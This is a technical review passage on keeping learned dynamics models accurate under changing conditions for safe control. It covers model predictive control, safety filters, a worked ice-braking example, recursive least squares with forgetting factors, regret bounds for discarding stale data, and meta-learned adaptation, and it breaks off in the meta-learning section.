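# Learning dynamics models that track a changing environment, and whether model adaptation limits safe control

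## Dynamics models, changing environments and the bottleneck claim

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers derive some dynamics models from physics and fit others to recorded data. Large neural networks that predict compressed representations of camera images, instead of positions and speeds, are called world models. Controllers for cars, drones, robot arms and industrial plants use dynamics models to compare the consequences of many actions before carrying one out.

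The method depends on the model staying accurate. When tyres wear, a road freezes or a drone picks up a parcel, the system changes and the model no longer matches it. Until new data correct the model, a plan that it predicts to be safe may be unsafe. The obvious remedy is to update the model faster and more reliably, but it is less clear whether this matters most for safety or whether something else fails first.

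### Model, planner and constraint

The vocabulary comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward which actions to take. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) divides a controlled system into the same three parts for both fields: a state space (the variables that describe the system), an action space (the controls available) and a dynamics function. Control engineers usually write the dynamics as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t$, a rule $f$ plus an outside disturbance $\eta_t$. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write them as a probability distribution over next states, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. For a braking car, the state is position and speed, the action is brake pressure, and $f$ gives the position and speed a fraction of a second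 later. An environment is non-stationary when $f$ or $p$ changes with time, so that the same action in the same state has different consequences at different times.

A planner is the part of the controller that uses the model to search for good actions. A standard method is model predictive control (MPC), which repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forward from the current state, a short way into the future, for many candidate sequences of actions.
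2. Score the predicted outcomes and pick the best sequence that breaks no constraint.
3. Carry out the first action of that sequence (some versions carry out the first few).
4. Measure the state that results, and start again.

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small working example in which a simulated disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Each time it replans, the planner scores 32 sequences of six actions, predicting each one twelve steps ahead, and then samples a second batch around the five best.

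Step 4 gives MPC some protection against model error, because each new plan starts from a measured state rather than a predicted one. But each plan still comes from the same model. *AdaJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for updating world models during use, points out that MPC optimises the wrong objective if that model is wrong. In the pushing experiment, replanning at every step instead of every fourth step completed 16.9 more tasks out of 64 under the training conditions. The gain fell to 8.2 tasks after a slight change in how far the block slides. There was no clear gain after larger changes, but by then the controller was failing at most tasks however often it replanned.

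*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the two standard forms of safety constraint: a safe set of states that the system must not leave, or a function of state and action that must stay below a threshold. Designers usually fix either one before deployment. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026), a study of collision avoidance for small drones and model race cars, uses a safe set of the form $h(x) \geq 0$, where $h$ is zero at the edge of an obstacle and positive outside it. A safety filter checks each proposed action. In the simplest version, it accepts an action only if the predicted value of $h$ at the next step is at least $(1 - \alpha)$ times the present value, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The vehicle may therefore approach an obstacle, but it may use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining margin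 at each step. Because the prediction comes from the dynamics model, an error in the model can let through an action that ends in a collision, even if the constraint is right and the filter is correctly built.

### How environments change

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, name drift, wear and changing operating conditions as reasons why the dynamics of real systems change. An aircraft's dynamics drift gradually as it burns fuel and grows lighter, so data from a minute ago are slightly wrong and data from an hour ago are more so. An abrupt change makes all earlier data outdated at once. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates an abrupt change by switching the dynamics at time step 300 without changing the sensors. MPC with a fixed model then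 followed its target with a persistent error. Conditions can also recur. The simulated quadrotor of AL-Sunni and colleagues flies through bands of wind that blow alternately left and right, so a description of the wind from two bands ago becomes correct again. Old data therefore become useful again, which does not happen under one-way drift.

A dynamics shift differs from a visit to unfamiliar states. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift exactly as a change in which the states, actions, observations and task stay the same, but the probabilities of the possible next states differ from those in training for at least one pair of state and action. A car that leaves the motorway for a mountain road enters unfamiliar states, but its tyres grip dry tarmac as before. Its model may be poor there for lack of data, and more data will fix it without any of the old data being discarded.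 When the motorway ices over, the model was trained on plenty of data about that road, but those data no longer describe how the car moves on it.

This matters for safety because a widely used warning signal responds to unfamiliarity and can miss a change in dynamics entirely. The signal is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task, which measures epistemic uncertainty, the error expected from a lack of data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested it on a simulated car with a slippery zone where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. None of the 1,500 training trajectories included such a zone. The networks agreed about as closely inside the zone as outside it, although their predictions there were all wrong, and the filter that relied on their disagreement let the car hit an obstacle. The gap between the predicted and observed states did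 rise sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. In practice, changed dynamics and unfamiliar states will often occur together, since a skidding car soon reaches speeds and angles that its training data never covered.

### A car, a wall and ice

A vehicle travels at 12 m/s towards a wall. According to its dynamics model, the brakes can slow it by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the planner calculates 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 m and starts braking 13 m from the wall to leave a 1 m margin. But ice has cut the real deceleration to 3 m/s², so the vehicle needs 12² / (2 × 3) = 24 m to stop. After 13 m its speed is √(12² − 2 × 3 × 13) = √66, and it hits the wall at about 8.1 m/s. The vehicle crashes because its dynamics model is out of date, even though the planner made no mistake and followed the right rule, which was to stop before the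 wall.

Whether a model update prevents the crash depends on when it arrives. To stop on ice, the vehicle must start braking at least 24 m from the wall. That is 11 m before the planned start of braking, a distance the vehicle covers in 0.92 seconds at 12 m/s. An update before that point prevents the crash. An update during braking, which may be the first time the low grip can be detected, comes too late because full braking is already the best action left. If the ice instead began only 20 m from the wall, even a controller with perfect and instant knowledge of the surface under its wheels would hit the wall at about 4.9 m/s. It would need to know about the ice before reaching it. The same problem arises in the highway simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), where the friction estimate changes only once the vehicle has entered the slippery stretch. If an obstacle lies on or beyond that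 stretch, braking alone may no longer avoid a collision.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fuller version of the example in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*. Their car starts at 12.44 m/s on dry road and after 23 m meets a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, which allows about 3 m/s² of braking. When the model's friction was fixed at 1.0, the dry-road value, the car crashed 200 m along the track. At 0.6, a wet-road value, it crashed at 262 m. At 0.3, it finished safely in 202.7 seconds, but it drove slowly even where the road had more grip. The adapting controller also started from an estimate of 1.0, but it corrected the estimate while driving and finished in 153.2 seconds without leaving its lane. It also has an extra feedback layer for tracking speed, which the fixed-friction controllers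 lack, so the model is not the only difference.

### The bottleneck claim as a test

The crash on the ice suggests that, in general, slow or unreliable updating of the model limits safe control after the environment changes. Tomashevskiy (2026) comes closest to this claim in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that when the environment changes faster than the learning system can safely adapt, a period of unsafe behaviour may be unavoidable without extra protection. But that argument concerns the whole learning system, and the simulated driving agent behind it does not plan with a dynamics model, so the paper cannot show whether a model or some other part was too slow.

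An experiment can test the bottleneck claim by varying only the model. The planner, the safety rule and the sequence of changes stay fixed while the controller runs with the outdated model, the updated model and the true dynamics. $V_{\text{old}}$, $V_{\text{upd}}$ and $V_{\text{true}}$ denote the corresponding rates of violations after each change. Updating lowers the violation rate by $V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{upd}}$, and perfect updating would lower it by a further $V_{\text{upd}} - V_{\text{true}}$. If $V_{\text{upd}}$ is high and $V_{\text{true}}$ is close to zero, the model was the limit. If violations stay high even with the true dynamics, the limit lies in the planner, the safety rule or the brakes.

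AL-Sunni and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. Their simulated quadrotor carries an unknown payload and descends through five gates of obstacles while the wind reverses three times without warning. They put different models inside the safety filter and flew each version from the same 26 starting points. Three established adaptive filters estimate an outside force during flight. The paper's new method keeps a bank of 11,341 candidate models and uses whichever best predicted the last tenth of a second.

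| Model inside the safety filter | Runs without collision | Runs that ended at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: no wind, drag or payload | 46% | 0% |
| Force estimate from a disturbance observer | 62% | 100% |
| Force estimate from L1 adaptive control | 69% | 92% |
| Force estimate with a shrinking robust margin | 88% | 100% |
| Best of 11,341 candidates | 100% | 100% |
| True parameters at every step | 100% | 100% |
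| Fixed worst case within stated bounds | 100% | 0% |

The collisions vanish with the true parameters, so the model was what limited the fixed filter in this task. The cause is less clear for the three force-estimating filters, which collided in between 12% and 38% of their runs. Slow estimation is only one possible reason. None of the three represents the way the payload weakens the vehicle's response to its rotors, so their estimates could settle and still be wrong. All their collisions also followed the same event: near an obstacle, the filter found no thrust that met its conditions, and the software fell back on the unfiltered command. A better fallback might have prevented some of these collisions with no change to the model. The worst-case filter avoided every obstacle, but only by climbing out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never coming back, so a fair test has to count finished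 tasks as well as violations.

It also has to allow for the errors that a learned model makes when nothing has changed. In an unchanging driving simulation in *V-OCBF* (2025), 99.5% of episodes were safe with the known dynamics, 98.3% with a fully trained model and 96.3% with a model trained for a quarter as long. Timing also matters, because a controller can cause a burst of accidents before it recovers. Tomashevskiy therefore measures violations over the first 1,000 steps after each switch and again from step 3,000 to step 5,000. In the main experiment, however, the traffic has an even chance of switching at every step, so each window contains many further switches. "The true model" should mean the current dynamics, as in the quadrotor experiment, unless the designer can know the next change in advance.

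Whether the model limits control can depend on the size of the change. In the block-pushing experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the same planner either the learned model or the simulator itself, then made the block slide further after each push. Before the change, the planner finished an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks with the learned model and 60 with the simulator. At the largest of four mild changes, it finished 4.0 and 44, so most of the loss came from the model. When the block slid at least twelve times as far as in training, the simulator did little better than the learned model in some settings, finishing 8 tasks at one and 3 at the next. The planner's candidate pushes and horizon suited a block that stops when released, and exact predictions could not make up for that. The failures were unfinished tasks, not accidents, so they show how an exact model can fail to help but do not measure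 safety. The *JEPA-TTT* experiments do not measure safety either. They keep the planner and reward fixed and find that updating the model raises the average task score from 0.267 to 0.678 across eight shifts.

Researchers take four approaches to keeping control safe when the environment changes. Some give recent data more weight so that the model stays current. Others train a model in advance on many variations of the system, so that it can adapt from a few observations. A third group does without an adapting model and uses either a fixed controller that works across a range of conditions or a policy that adjusts its actions without predicting their results. A fourth group accepts that the model will be wrong, puts a bound on the error, and permits only actions that are safe for every error within the bound. These groups disagree about whether faster adaptation makes control unstable, whether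 to discard old data, whether a more accurate model makes control safer, and how fast the world can change before no controller can keep up.

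## Keeping the model current by discounting old data

In the quadrotor experiment of AL-Sunni and colleagues, the collisions stopped when the safety filter used the true parameters. The most direct way to get close to that result is to keep estimating the parameters during operation and give recent measurements more weight than old ones. There are good reasons to do this. Once the model is right, the planner and the safety filter can stay as they are. The designer doesn't need a list of possible changes, because worn tyres, ice and a heavy load all make the measured motion differ from the prediction. The standard algorithm also needs little memory, since it stores a short summary of the data instead of the data themselves. Control engineers have used it for decades, so they know how it fails and can fix most of the failures.

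### Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor

The algorithm, recursive least squares, works for any model that is linear in its unknown parameters. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, a standard textbook, derive it for linear systems of any size, but a braking car with one unknown is enough to show the steps. Let $\varphi_t$ be the brake setting at time step $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_t$ be the measured deceleration. The unknown $\theta$ is the deceleration at full braking, which is 6 m/s² on the dry road and 3 m/s² on ice. The model is $y_t = \varphi_t^\top \theta$ plus measurement noise. (With several parameters, $\varphi_t$ and $\theta$ become vectors, which is why the transpose sign appears.)

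Least squares picks the $\theta$ with the smallest total of squared prediction errors. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, a number slightly below 1, multiplies the weight of every past error at each new step:

$$J_t(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-i}\,(y_i - \varphi_i^\top \theta)^2$$

The newest error has weight 1, the one before it $\lambda$, and the one before that $\lambda^2$. Setting the derivative of $J_t$ to zero gives the best estimate $\hat\theta_t$:

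$$R_t\,\hat\theta_t = b_t, \qquad R_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-i} \varphi_i \varphi_i^\top, \qquad b_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-i} \varphi_i y_i$$

$R_t$ is the information matrix, which measures how much the weighted data reveal about each parameter. Computing these sums afresh would take all past data at every step. But each sum follows from its previous value:

$$R_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + \varphi_t \varphi_t^\top, \qquad b_t = \lambda b_{t-1} + \varphi_t y_t$$

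Now replace $b_{t-1}$ by $R_{t-1}\hat\theta_{t-1}$, and $\lambda R_{t-1}$ by $R_t - \varphi_t\varphi_t^\top$. Multiplying through by $P_t = R_t^{-1}$ leaves

$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + P_t \varphi_t\,(y_t - \varphi_t^\top \hat\theta_{t-1})$$

The new estimate is the old one plus a correction proportional to the latest prediction error. The factor $P_t\varphi_t$ is the gain. A standard identity for matrix inverses gives $P_t$ directly from $P_{t-1}$, so the computer never has to invert a matrix:

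$$P_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(P_{t-1} - \frac{P_{t-1}\varphi_t\varphi_t^\top P_{t-1}}{\lambda + \varphi_t^\top P_{t-1}\varphi_t}\right)$$

The weights $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the estimate effectively uses about 20 samples at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$. Landau and colleagues call this range typical for slowly changing parameters. *Passive Identification of Unequal Phase Grid Impedances by Phase-Domain Source Cancellation* (2026), which applies the algorithm to electricity grids, defines the memory as $-1/\ln\lambda$ samples, the age at which a sample's weight has dropped to about 37%. The two definitions differ by less than one sample at both values of $\lambda$.

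With $\lambda = 1$, every sample keeps its full weight and the gain shrinks towards zero. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, attribute the development of so many versions of forgetting to this slow adaptation. Suppose that the car has recorded 1,000 measurements at full braking on dry road when the road turns to ice. Ignoring noise, the estimate comes within 0.5 m/s² of the new value after 35 measurements at $\lambda = 0.95$, after 179 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and after 5,000 at $\lambda = 1$. At 100 measurements per second, the car would cover about 4 m, 21 m and 600 m in those times if it were moving at 12 m/s.

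### The price of a short memory

With a short memory, the estimate is averaged over fewer samples, so measurement noise affects it more. Bruce, Goel and Bernstein (2020) prove in *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting* that with noisy data and a constant forgetting factor $\lambda$, the estimate does not converge to the true value unless $\lambda = 1$, even if the parameter is constant.

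The simplest case shows how lag and noise trade off. Let a parameter change by a random step of variance $q$ at each time step, and let the controller measure it directly with noise of variance $r$. When $\varphi_t$ is always 1, $P_t$ settles at $1-\lambda$, so the algorithm corrects the estimate by a constant fraction $\mu = 1 - \lambda$ of each prediction error. Write $e_t$ for the gap between the parameter and the estimate available when step $t$ begins. One update shrinks the gap by the factor $1-\mu$, lets in a fraction $\mu$ of the noise $v_t$, and is followed by a new random step $w_t$:

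$$e_{t+1} = (1-\mu)\,e_t - \mu v_t + w_t$$

The three parts are independent, so their variances add. In the steady state the variance $V$ of the gap is the same before and after the update, which means that $V = (1-\mu)^2 V + \mu^2 r + q$. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{q + \mu^2 r}{2\mu - \mu^2}$$

The $q$ in the numerator is the cost of lagging behind, and $\mu^2 r$ is the cost of following noise. With $q = 0.0001$ and $r = 0.01$:

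| Gain $\mu$ | Approximate memory | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 samples | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| 0.1 | 10 samples | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 2 samples | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |

The best gain here is about 0.095. In general it depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $r$, which makes it hard to choose in advance. If the drift variance rises a hundredfold, to 0.01, the best gain becomes 0.62, and a controller that keeps the gain at 0.1 has more than three times the lowest possible error. A high gain can also make the closed loop unstable. The formula does not account for this because it contains no controller.

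Drift in one direction, such as that caused by wear or fuel burn, produces more error than random drift. Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, prove a general error bound that reduces to the formula above for random steps that average zero. When the steps do not cancel, the error from lag grows with $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$. A parameter that moves by 0.01 in the same direction at every step has the same mean squared step as in the table. But at a gain of 0.1 the estimate trails it by 0.1, and the mean squared error is about 0.0105, ten times as high as with random steps.

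A cleverer algorithm can remove only part of this error. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total squared error of a constant-gain tracker over $T$ steps. For direct measurements with independent noise, the bound is

$$\frac{e_1^2}{\mu} + \frac{\mu r T}{2-\mu} + \frac{W}{\mu^2}$$

where $e_1$ is the initial error and $W$ is the sum of the squared changes in the parameter. With a good starting value and the best constant gain, the total error grows as $(rT)^{2/3}W^{1/3}$, so cutting $W$ to an eighth only halves it. Khodadadian also proves that no estimator can improve on this scaling in the worst case, even one that sees all future measurements before it gives any estimate. The proof holds for Gaussian noise and a stated range of $W$. Its constants are far apart (2 in the upper bound, 1/4096 in the lower), so it settles how the error scales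 but leaves its exact size open. Part of a model's lag therefore comes from the measurements, and reducing it takes better sensors or prior knowledge of the change.

Engineers usually find $\lambda$ by trial and error, and Bruce and colleagues call the algorithm's performance extremely sensitive to it. Engineers can instead vary $\lambda$ during operation. One rule from Landau and colleagues lowers it when the prediction error is large and returns it to 1 as the error vanishes. The rule discounts old data faster after a change and more slowly in quiet periods, but a burst of noise also produces large errors and causes the rule to discard good data. Khodadadian instead runs several trackers with different gains and combines their estimates according to how accurate each has been. The combination does nearly as well as the best tracker in the set, but scoring the trackers requires an extra,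 unbiased observation of the true value, which a controller in operation may not have.

### When the data contain no information

The formula assumes that every measurement carries information about the parameter. A car that is not braking has $\varphi_t = 0$, so its measured deceleration gives no information about its brakes. With several parameters, missing information can be harder to notice. A car cruising at constant speed and constant throttle produces plenty of data, but a strong engine with high drag fits the data as well as a weak engine with low drag.

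Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Lai and Bernstein define it as the existence of a window length $N$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every starting time $k$,

$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+N-1} \varphi_i \varphi_i^\top \succeq \alpha I$$

Every stretch of $N$ steps must contain at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of parameters. If this holds and the data and gain meet certain bounds, the error of a wide family of forgetting methods provably ends up below a fixed limit, even when the parameters keep changing. The limit depends on how far the parameters can move in one step and on the size of the noise. A safety filter could use this limit as its margin, but only while the data remain this informative.

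Forgetting does harm when excitation stops. The update for the information matrix becomes $R_t = \lambda R_{t-1}$, so the estimator loses old information without gaining any new, and $P_t$ grows by a factor of $1/\lambda$ per step without limit. Engineers call this estimator windup. Suppose the car has braked fully for some time with $\lambda = 0.95$, so $P_t$ is 0.05, and then coasts for 200 steps, or two seconds. $P_t$ rises to about 1,430. If the driver then brakes at a tenth of full pressure and the sensor is off by 0.3 m/s², this one measurement moves the estimate of full braking by 2.8 m/s², nearly as far as a real change from dry road to ice would. Before the coasting, the same measurement would have moved it by less than 0.002 m/s².

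The simplest fix is to stop updating when new data carry little information. The study of electricity grids describes a gate that accepts a sample only if a measure of its excitation exceeds a threshold; otherwise the estimator keeps its old information. Directional forgetting discounts old information only in the directions that the new sample covers. Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, point out that directional forgetting generally converges more slowly than uniform forgetting, and that in some versions the gain in certain directions can fall to zero, after which the estimator cannot track changes there. They instead add a small constant $\delta$ to the information in every direction at every step. From a suitable starting value, the information then never drops below $\delta/(1-\lambda)$, which caps the gain.

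*Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three repairs in models that MPC then used to control a wheeled robot with slipping wheels and a flapping-wing micro aircraft. These were Koopman models, which replace the state with a longer list of functions of the state in which the dynamics are approximately linear, so that recursive least squares can handle a nonlinear robot. The first repair was directional forgetting. The second rescaled $P_t$ at each step to keep the sum of its diagonal entries constant. The third left $P_t$ unchanged whenever the prediction error was small, but still updated the parameters. All three gave reliable tracking when the functions in the list had bounded values. With functions that can grow without limit, such as polynomials, the models still predicted well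 on data from outside the controller's own runs, but control failed in one case, so low prediction error on such data does not guarantee that a planner can use the model.

A further repair pulls the estimate back towards a trusted starting model whenever data are lacking. Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, updates the estimate and its matrix $P$ between measurements by

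$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \theta_0 + \rho\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0), \qquad P \leftarrow \rho^2 P + (1-\rho^2)\,Q$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model identified before deployment, $Q$ is its initial uncertainty and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. $P$ then always stays between $(1-\rho^2)Q$ and $Q$, whatever the data, so the gain can neither explode nor vanish. In Lazar's tests on an academic example, a wheeled robot and a power system, all with changes in the plant and little excitation, this estimator had the lowest overall tracking error of those compared. But it has a cost when the system has changed for good. During a quiet spell on a frozen road, the estimate slides back towards the dry-road value.

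### Dual control

Lazar also explains that information is scarce because a controller that performs well produces data with little excitation. A car that stays in its lane with tiny steering corrections collects almost no data on how its tyres respond to a sharp swerve. This gap is a problem for safety because the data cover emergency manoeuvres least.

Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum analysed the conflict between steering a system well and learning about it, under the name dual control. Each action both steers the system and produces information that improves later actions. An optimal controller would accept slightly worse steering now whenever the information is worth more later. Finding the exact balance requires planning over everything the controller might learn, which takes too much computation for most practical systems. Engineers therefore usually add small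 test signals or reward the controller for visiting states where its model is uncertain.

A driver who taps the brakes on a cold morning to check for ice is practising dual control. If the deceleration sensor has a standard error of 0.3 m/s², one measurement at a tenth of full brake pressure gives the full-braking deceleration only to within about 3 m/s², which is too imprecise to distinguish dry road from ice. Averaging 36 such measurements reduces the error to about 0.5 m/s², which is small enough. At 100 measurements per second, the tap lasts 0.36 seconds and slows the car by about 0.2 m/s on a dry road.

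*Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) studies how the excitation added to a system with fixed parameters can fade over time while the parameter estimates still converge. If the parameters can change at any moment, the excitation has to continue, because earlier data may no longer describe the current system.

### Why a model fitted to all past data becomes confidently wrong

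Many learned dynamics models are too complicated for recursive least squares. Iten and colleagues extend the argument for forgetting to general nonlinear dynamics. In their setting, a system repeats a task in episodes of $T$ steps. The dynamics $f_n$ are fixed within episode $n$ but may change between episodes. After each episode, the algorithm refits its model and its policy, the rule that selects actions.

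Their theory uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from samples. For any state and action $z$, it gives a prediction $m(z)$ and a standard deviation $s(z)$, which serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The method relies on a kernel $k$, a function that states how similar two points are. With noise variance $r$, the uncertainty is

$$s^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + rI)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}$$

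where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between $z$ and each data point, and $K$ lists those among the data points themselves. The observed next states do not appear in this formula. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the system has been and ignores what happened there. More data at the same place always lower it, even if the new data contradict the old.

A plain average has the same flaw. After 1,000 measurements of the brakes on dry road and 10 on ice, the average is 5.97 m/s². If each measurement has a standard error of 0.3, the textbook formula gives the average a standard error of 0.009. The true value is now 3, so the estimate is off by more than 300 times its standard error. A safety filter that used this standard error as its margin would allow braking too late to avoid the wall.

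Iten and colleagues correct the error bound by adding a term for drift. If the model uses data from the last $p$ episodes, then with high probability

$$|f_n(z) - m(z)| \;\le\; \beta\, s(z) \;+\; \xi \sum_{i=n-p}^{n-1} \lVert f_{i+1} - f_i \rVert$$

for each component of the state. The part $\beta s(z)$ is the usual uncertainty from limited data, which shrinks as data accumulate. The sum adds up all the change in the dynamics since the oldest retained episode, and the factor $\xi$ itself grows at least with the square root of $p$. Under steady drift, keeping twice as many episodes therefore makes the drift term at least 2.8 times as large. Nothing in the data supplies its size directly. The designer has to assume how much the dynamics can change, and the bound is only as good as that assumption.

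The same two sources of error carry over to performance. Let $J(\pi, f_n)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in an episode under the real dynamics, and $J(\pi, m)$ the total that the model predicts. Iten and colleagues prove that

$$|J(\pi, f_n) - J(\pi, m)| \;\le\; B + c\,\Sigma(\pi)$$

Here $\Sigma(\pi)$ is the uncertainty $s$ summed along the policy's path, and $B$ is proportional to the drift in the retained data and to $T^2$. A planner can lower $\Sigma(\pi)$ by staying where data are plentiful, but $B$ is the same for every policy. Within this bound, driving cautiously therefore does not reduce the error from stale data, and the only way to reduce $B$ is to retain fewer old episodes.

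### Resets, sliding windows and the regret bound

They compare two ways of dropping old data. One empties the data store every $H$ episodes, so the model has almost no data just after a reset and up to $H$ episodes of possibly stale data just before the next. The other keeps a sliding window of the last $w$ episodes, so the amount of data stays constant once the window has filled. Both algorithms choose their policy by maximising predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. This is a form of dual control, because the bonus sends the system to places where the model is poor. A designer concerned with safety would often want to subtract the uncertainty instead.

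The measure of success is dynamic regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with using the best policy for each episode's own dynamics. With $p$ standing for $H$ or $w$, and apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most of the order of

$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}} \;+\; \gamma_p\, p^{3/2} P_N$$

$P_N$ is the total change in the dynamics over all $N$ episodes. $\gamma_p$ measures how much there is to learn from $p$ episodes, and it grows slowly for common kernels. As $p$ rises, the learning term on the left falls because a model with more data predicts better, while the drift term on the right rises because more of the data are stale. This is the trade-off between noise and lag from the one-parameter formula, with the number of retained episodes in place of the gain.

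Setting the two terms equal and ignoring $\gamma_p$ gives $p = \sqrt{N/P_N}$. Over 10,000 episodes, this means a memory of 100 episodes if the total change $P_N$ is 1, and 10 episodes if it is 100. Since $P_N$ is rarely known beforehand, Iten and colleagues choose $H$ proportional to $\gamma_N^{1/4}N^{1/2}$, which makes the regret at most of order $\gamma_N^{11/8}(1+P_N)N^{3/4}$. If $P_N$ grows only as the logarithm of $N$, this bound grows more slowly than $N$ for common kernels, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. For a model that keeps all its data, the bound includes a term of order $N^{3/2}P_N$, so it provides no useful guarantee once the dynamics change.

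The favourable result holds only if the change slows down over time. If a machine wears at a constant rate, $P_N$ is proportional to $N$. The best window then has a fixed length, and the bound on average loss per episode doesn't shrink as more episodes are run.

### Tests in simulation and on a model car

In the first simulation, a Gaussian process learns to control a pendulum whose maximum torque starts to fall at episode 10, down to half its original value. Both versions with forgetting recovered after the change, while the regret of the baseline, the same algorithm without forgetting, kept rising linearly.

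Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so the larger tests use five neural networks and substitute their disagreement for $s(z)$. The simulated robots range from a pendulum to a humanoid, and their actuators weaken exponentially, in most cases to 20–30% of full strength. All the methods performed about equally until the decay began, after which the baseline accumulated much more regret than either forgetting version. The networks also needed partial resets of their parameters, because discarding data does not erase what a network has already learned from it. Replacing 20% of each parameter with a random new value worked best overall. Larger resets did more harm to the policy than to the dynamics model, because a damaged policy immediately picks bad actions.

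The hardware test used a radio-controlled car that had to turn and park at a target. At full throttle, the best technique was to slide into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to 25% of its initial value over three episodes, so the car could no longer slide and had to park normally. By episode 30, the version with resets could do this, but the baseline could not. The returns are averages over six random seeds.

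The timing of the reset favoured this result. The algorithm emptied its data store every 15 episodes, and one of these resets came almost exactly when the throttle began to fall. If the decay had started just after a reset, the model would have mixed old and new data for most of the next 15 episodes. The car test therefore shows the benefit of dropping stale data at about the right moment, which in practice would require luck or a method that detects the change. The sliding window does not depend on such timing, but Iten and colleagues did not test it on the car.

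They set the memory by hand in all the tests, at values as different as 20 episodes for the pendulum and 1,200 for a two-legged walker. They leave automatic selection to future work, along with abrupt and cyclic changes, for which old data may become useful again. The exponential decay in the experiments also levels off, so its total change stays finite however long the run, which is the case where the regret bound is most favourable.

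None of the experiments measures safety. Regret adds up lost reward, so one episode that earns nothing because of a crash counts the same as ten episodes that each fall 10% short of the best. A weaker throttle also makes the car slower, and the car's typical failure is a bad parking position. Weaker brakes would be a harder test. These results differ most from the ice example in when the model is updated. The algorithm refits its model between episodes and assumes that nothing changes during one, but a vehicle that meets ice on its way to a wall has to correct its model before the episode ends. Iten and colleagues describe continuous operation under changing dynamics as an open problem.

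## Training a model in advance to adapt quickly

If a car hits ice while heading toward a wall, its controller has about a second to correct its model. Recursive least squares can do this when the model has one or two unknown parameters. But a neural network that predicts a legged robot's motion or its next camera image can have millions or billions of adjustable weights, and a second of data cannot determine them from scratch. Many researchers therefore do most of the learning before deployment, training the model on many variants of the system, with different floors, loads and broken parts, so that a few observations are enough to identify the current one. The drawback is that someone has to choose the variants beforehand.

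### A model trained to be adjusted

*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a real robot. Its method, a form of meta-learning, trains the model's weights to predict well after a small adjustment, whereas ordinary training optimizes them to predict well on average over all the recorded data.

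The training data are short stretches of movement from many variants. The algorithm splits each stretch into $M$ past steps and $K$ future steps. It first moves the weights $\theta$ by one gradient step, in the direction that makes the past steps more probable under the model:

$$\theta' = \theta + \psi\,\nabla_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=t-M}^{t-1} \log p_\theta(s_{m+1}\mid s_m, a_m)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next state that actually occurred, and $\psi$ is the size of the step. The algorithm then scores the adjusted weights $\theta'$ on the future steps, and picks the $\theta$ and $\psi$ with the best average score over all stretches:

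$$\min_{\theta,\,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=t}^{t+K-1}\log p_{\theta'}(s_{k+1}\mid s_k, a_k)\right]$$

Because the score depends on $\theta'$, the starting weights $\theta$ only have to be within one step of a good model for each variant, and need not describe any variant accurately themselves.

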